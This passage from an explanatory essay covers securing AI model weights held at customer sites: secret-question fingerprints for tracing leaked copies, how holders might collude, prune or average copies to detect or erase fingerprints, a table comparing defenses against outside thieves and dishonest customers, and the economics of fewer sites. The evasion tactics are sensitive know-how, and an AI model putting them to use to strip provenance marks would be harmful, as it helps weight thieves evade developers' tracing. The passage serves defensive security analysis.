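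Reading such a label requires the stolen file. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) instead describes training the model to give particular unusual replies to secret questions, so that the developer can check a suspicious service by asking it those questions. The paper reports adding 24,576 of these fingerprints to a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming it. In a test that started with 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived ordinary further training.

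A developer needs many fingerprints partly because a thief can block a fingerprint's question once the developer has used it. Thieves can also try to damage the fingerprints by deleting less important weights or blending the model with another one. *EverTracer* (2025) tests a different kind of fingerprint against both attacks, but leaves testing against a method designed specifically to erase fingerprints to future work.

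Several holders can also work together. If three banks put the same question to their copies and get different replies, they have probably found a fingerprint and can refuse to answer. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. In one experiment, they simulated 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. With 2,048 fingerprints, three colluding holders would share about 29. Their copies would give the same replies to those, so the holders would answer as usual and reveal the fingerprints. An innocent holder's copy would contain only about 7 of the 29. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, the method nearly always identified at least one of the three, though it isn't guaranteed to identify them all.

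The number of fingerprints needed to guarantee this rises steeply with the size of the group. By their formula, five colluders require over 15,000 times as many as two. They expect groups to stay small because running five models costs five times as much as running one. But holders can average their copies into a single model that costs no more to run than one copy. *BlackCATT* (2026) shows that simple fingerprints don't reliably survive averaging, and warns that someone might leak an earlier, less protected version instead. For an AI developer, that could be an unmarked test copy.

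*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that tracing begins only after colluders have combined their copies into one model. It proposes a way to make combined copies of an image generator unusable. A thief with one copy could still run it, but would have to leave the fingerprint in place or remove it some other way.

A fingerprint identifies the source of leaked weights but can't bring them back, as the Miqu leak illustrates. It also identifies only the site, not the person responsible. If hackers steal the weights from a bank, the fingerprint identifies the bank, which may be a victim too. If a state uses its copy in secret, the developer can't check that copy for a fingerprint.

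Fingerprints are still worth having because they require few resources. The developer can use them to identify which site to fix before sending out the next model, and they may deter people who have something to lose. *BlackCATT* notes that colluders have no reliable way to estimate their chances of being caught.

### When the customer is the thief

A dishonest customer controls the machine and the building and has plenty of time. The table compares how well the measures work against such a customer and against an outsider.

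| Measure | Against an outside thief | Against the customer |
|---|---|---|
| No copy at the site | Works | Works |
| Weaker or older model | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Split model | Works if the exposed part is of little use alone | The same |
| Scattering weights in memory, as in CloakLM | Slows down thieves who can't control the server's software | Fails if the customer runs the server |
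| Scrambling that relies on sealed hardware | Works until someone defeats the hardware or the scrambling | The same, but the customer can attack the hardware in private |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down remote thieves | Mostly fail |
| Fingerprints | Identify the site if the copy surfaces | Identify the customer if the copy surfaces |

Only the first three reliably work against the customer, because they keep the complete, up-to-date model off the customer's site. Fingerprints can help if the customer is a company with assets and a reputation, but they help much less if it is a government outside any court's jurisdiction.

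### Fewer sites instead

Centralizing copies, as RAND advises, avoids most of these complications. Cutting the number of equally risky sites from thirty to ten lowers the chance of a leak about as much as reducing the risk at each of the thirty by two thirds. Scrambling or data limits might achieve that large a reduction against some thieves, but none of these experiments measured how much a defense lowers the yearly risk at a real site.

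Closing a site means losing the customer, so whether to close it depends on what the site earns. Suppose a leak would cost the developer and the public $10 billion, and one bank brings in $5 million a year in profit. Keeping a copy at the bank is worthwhile only if the risk of it leaking is below about 0.05% a year, and few operators could credibly promise that for their machine rooms. If the bank instead took an older model whose leak would cost $100 million, and the profit stayed the same, the limit would be 5% a year.
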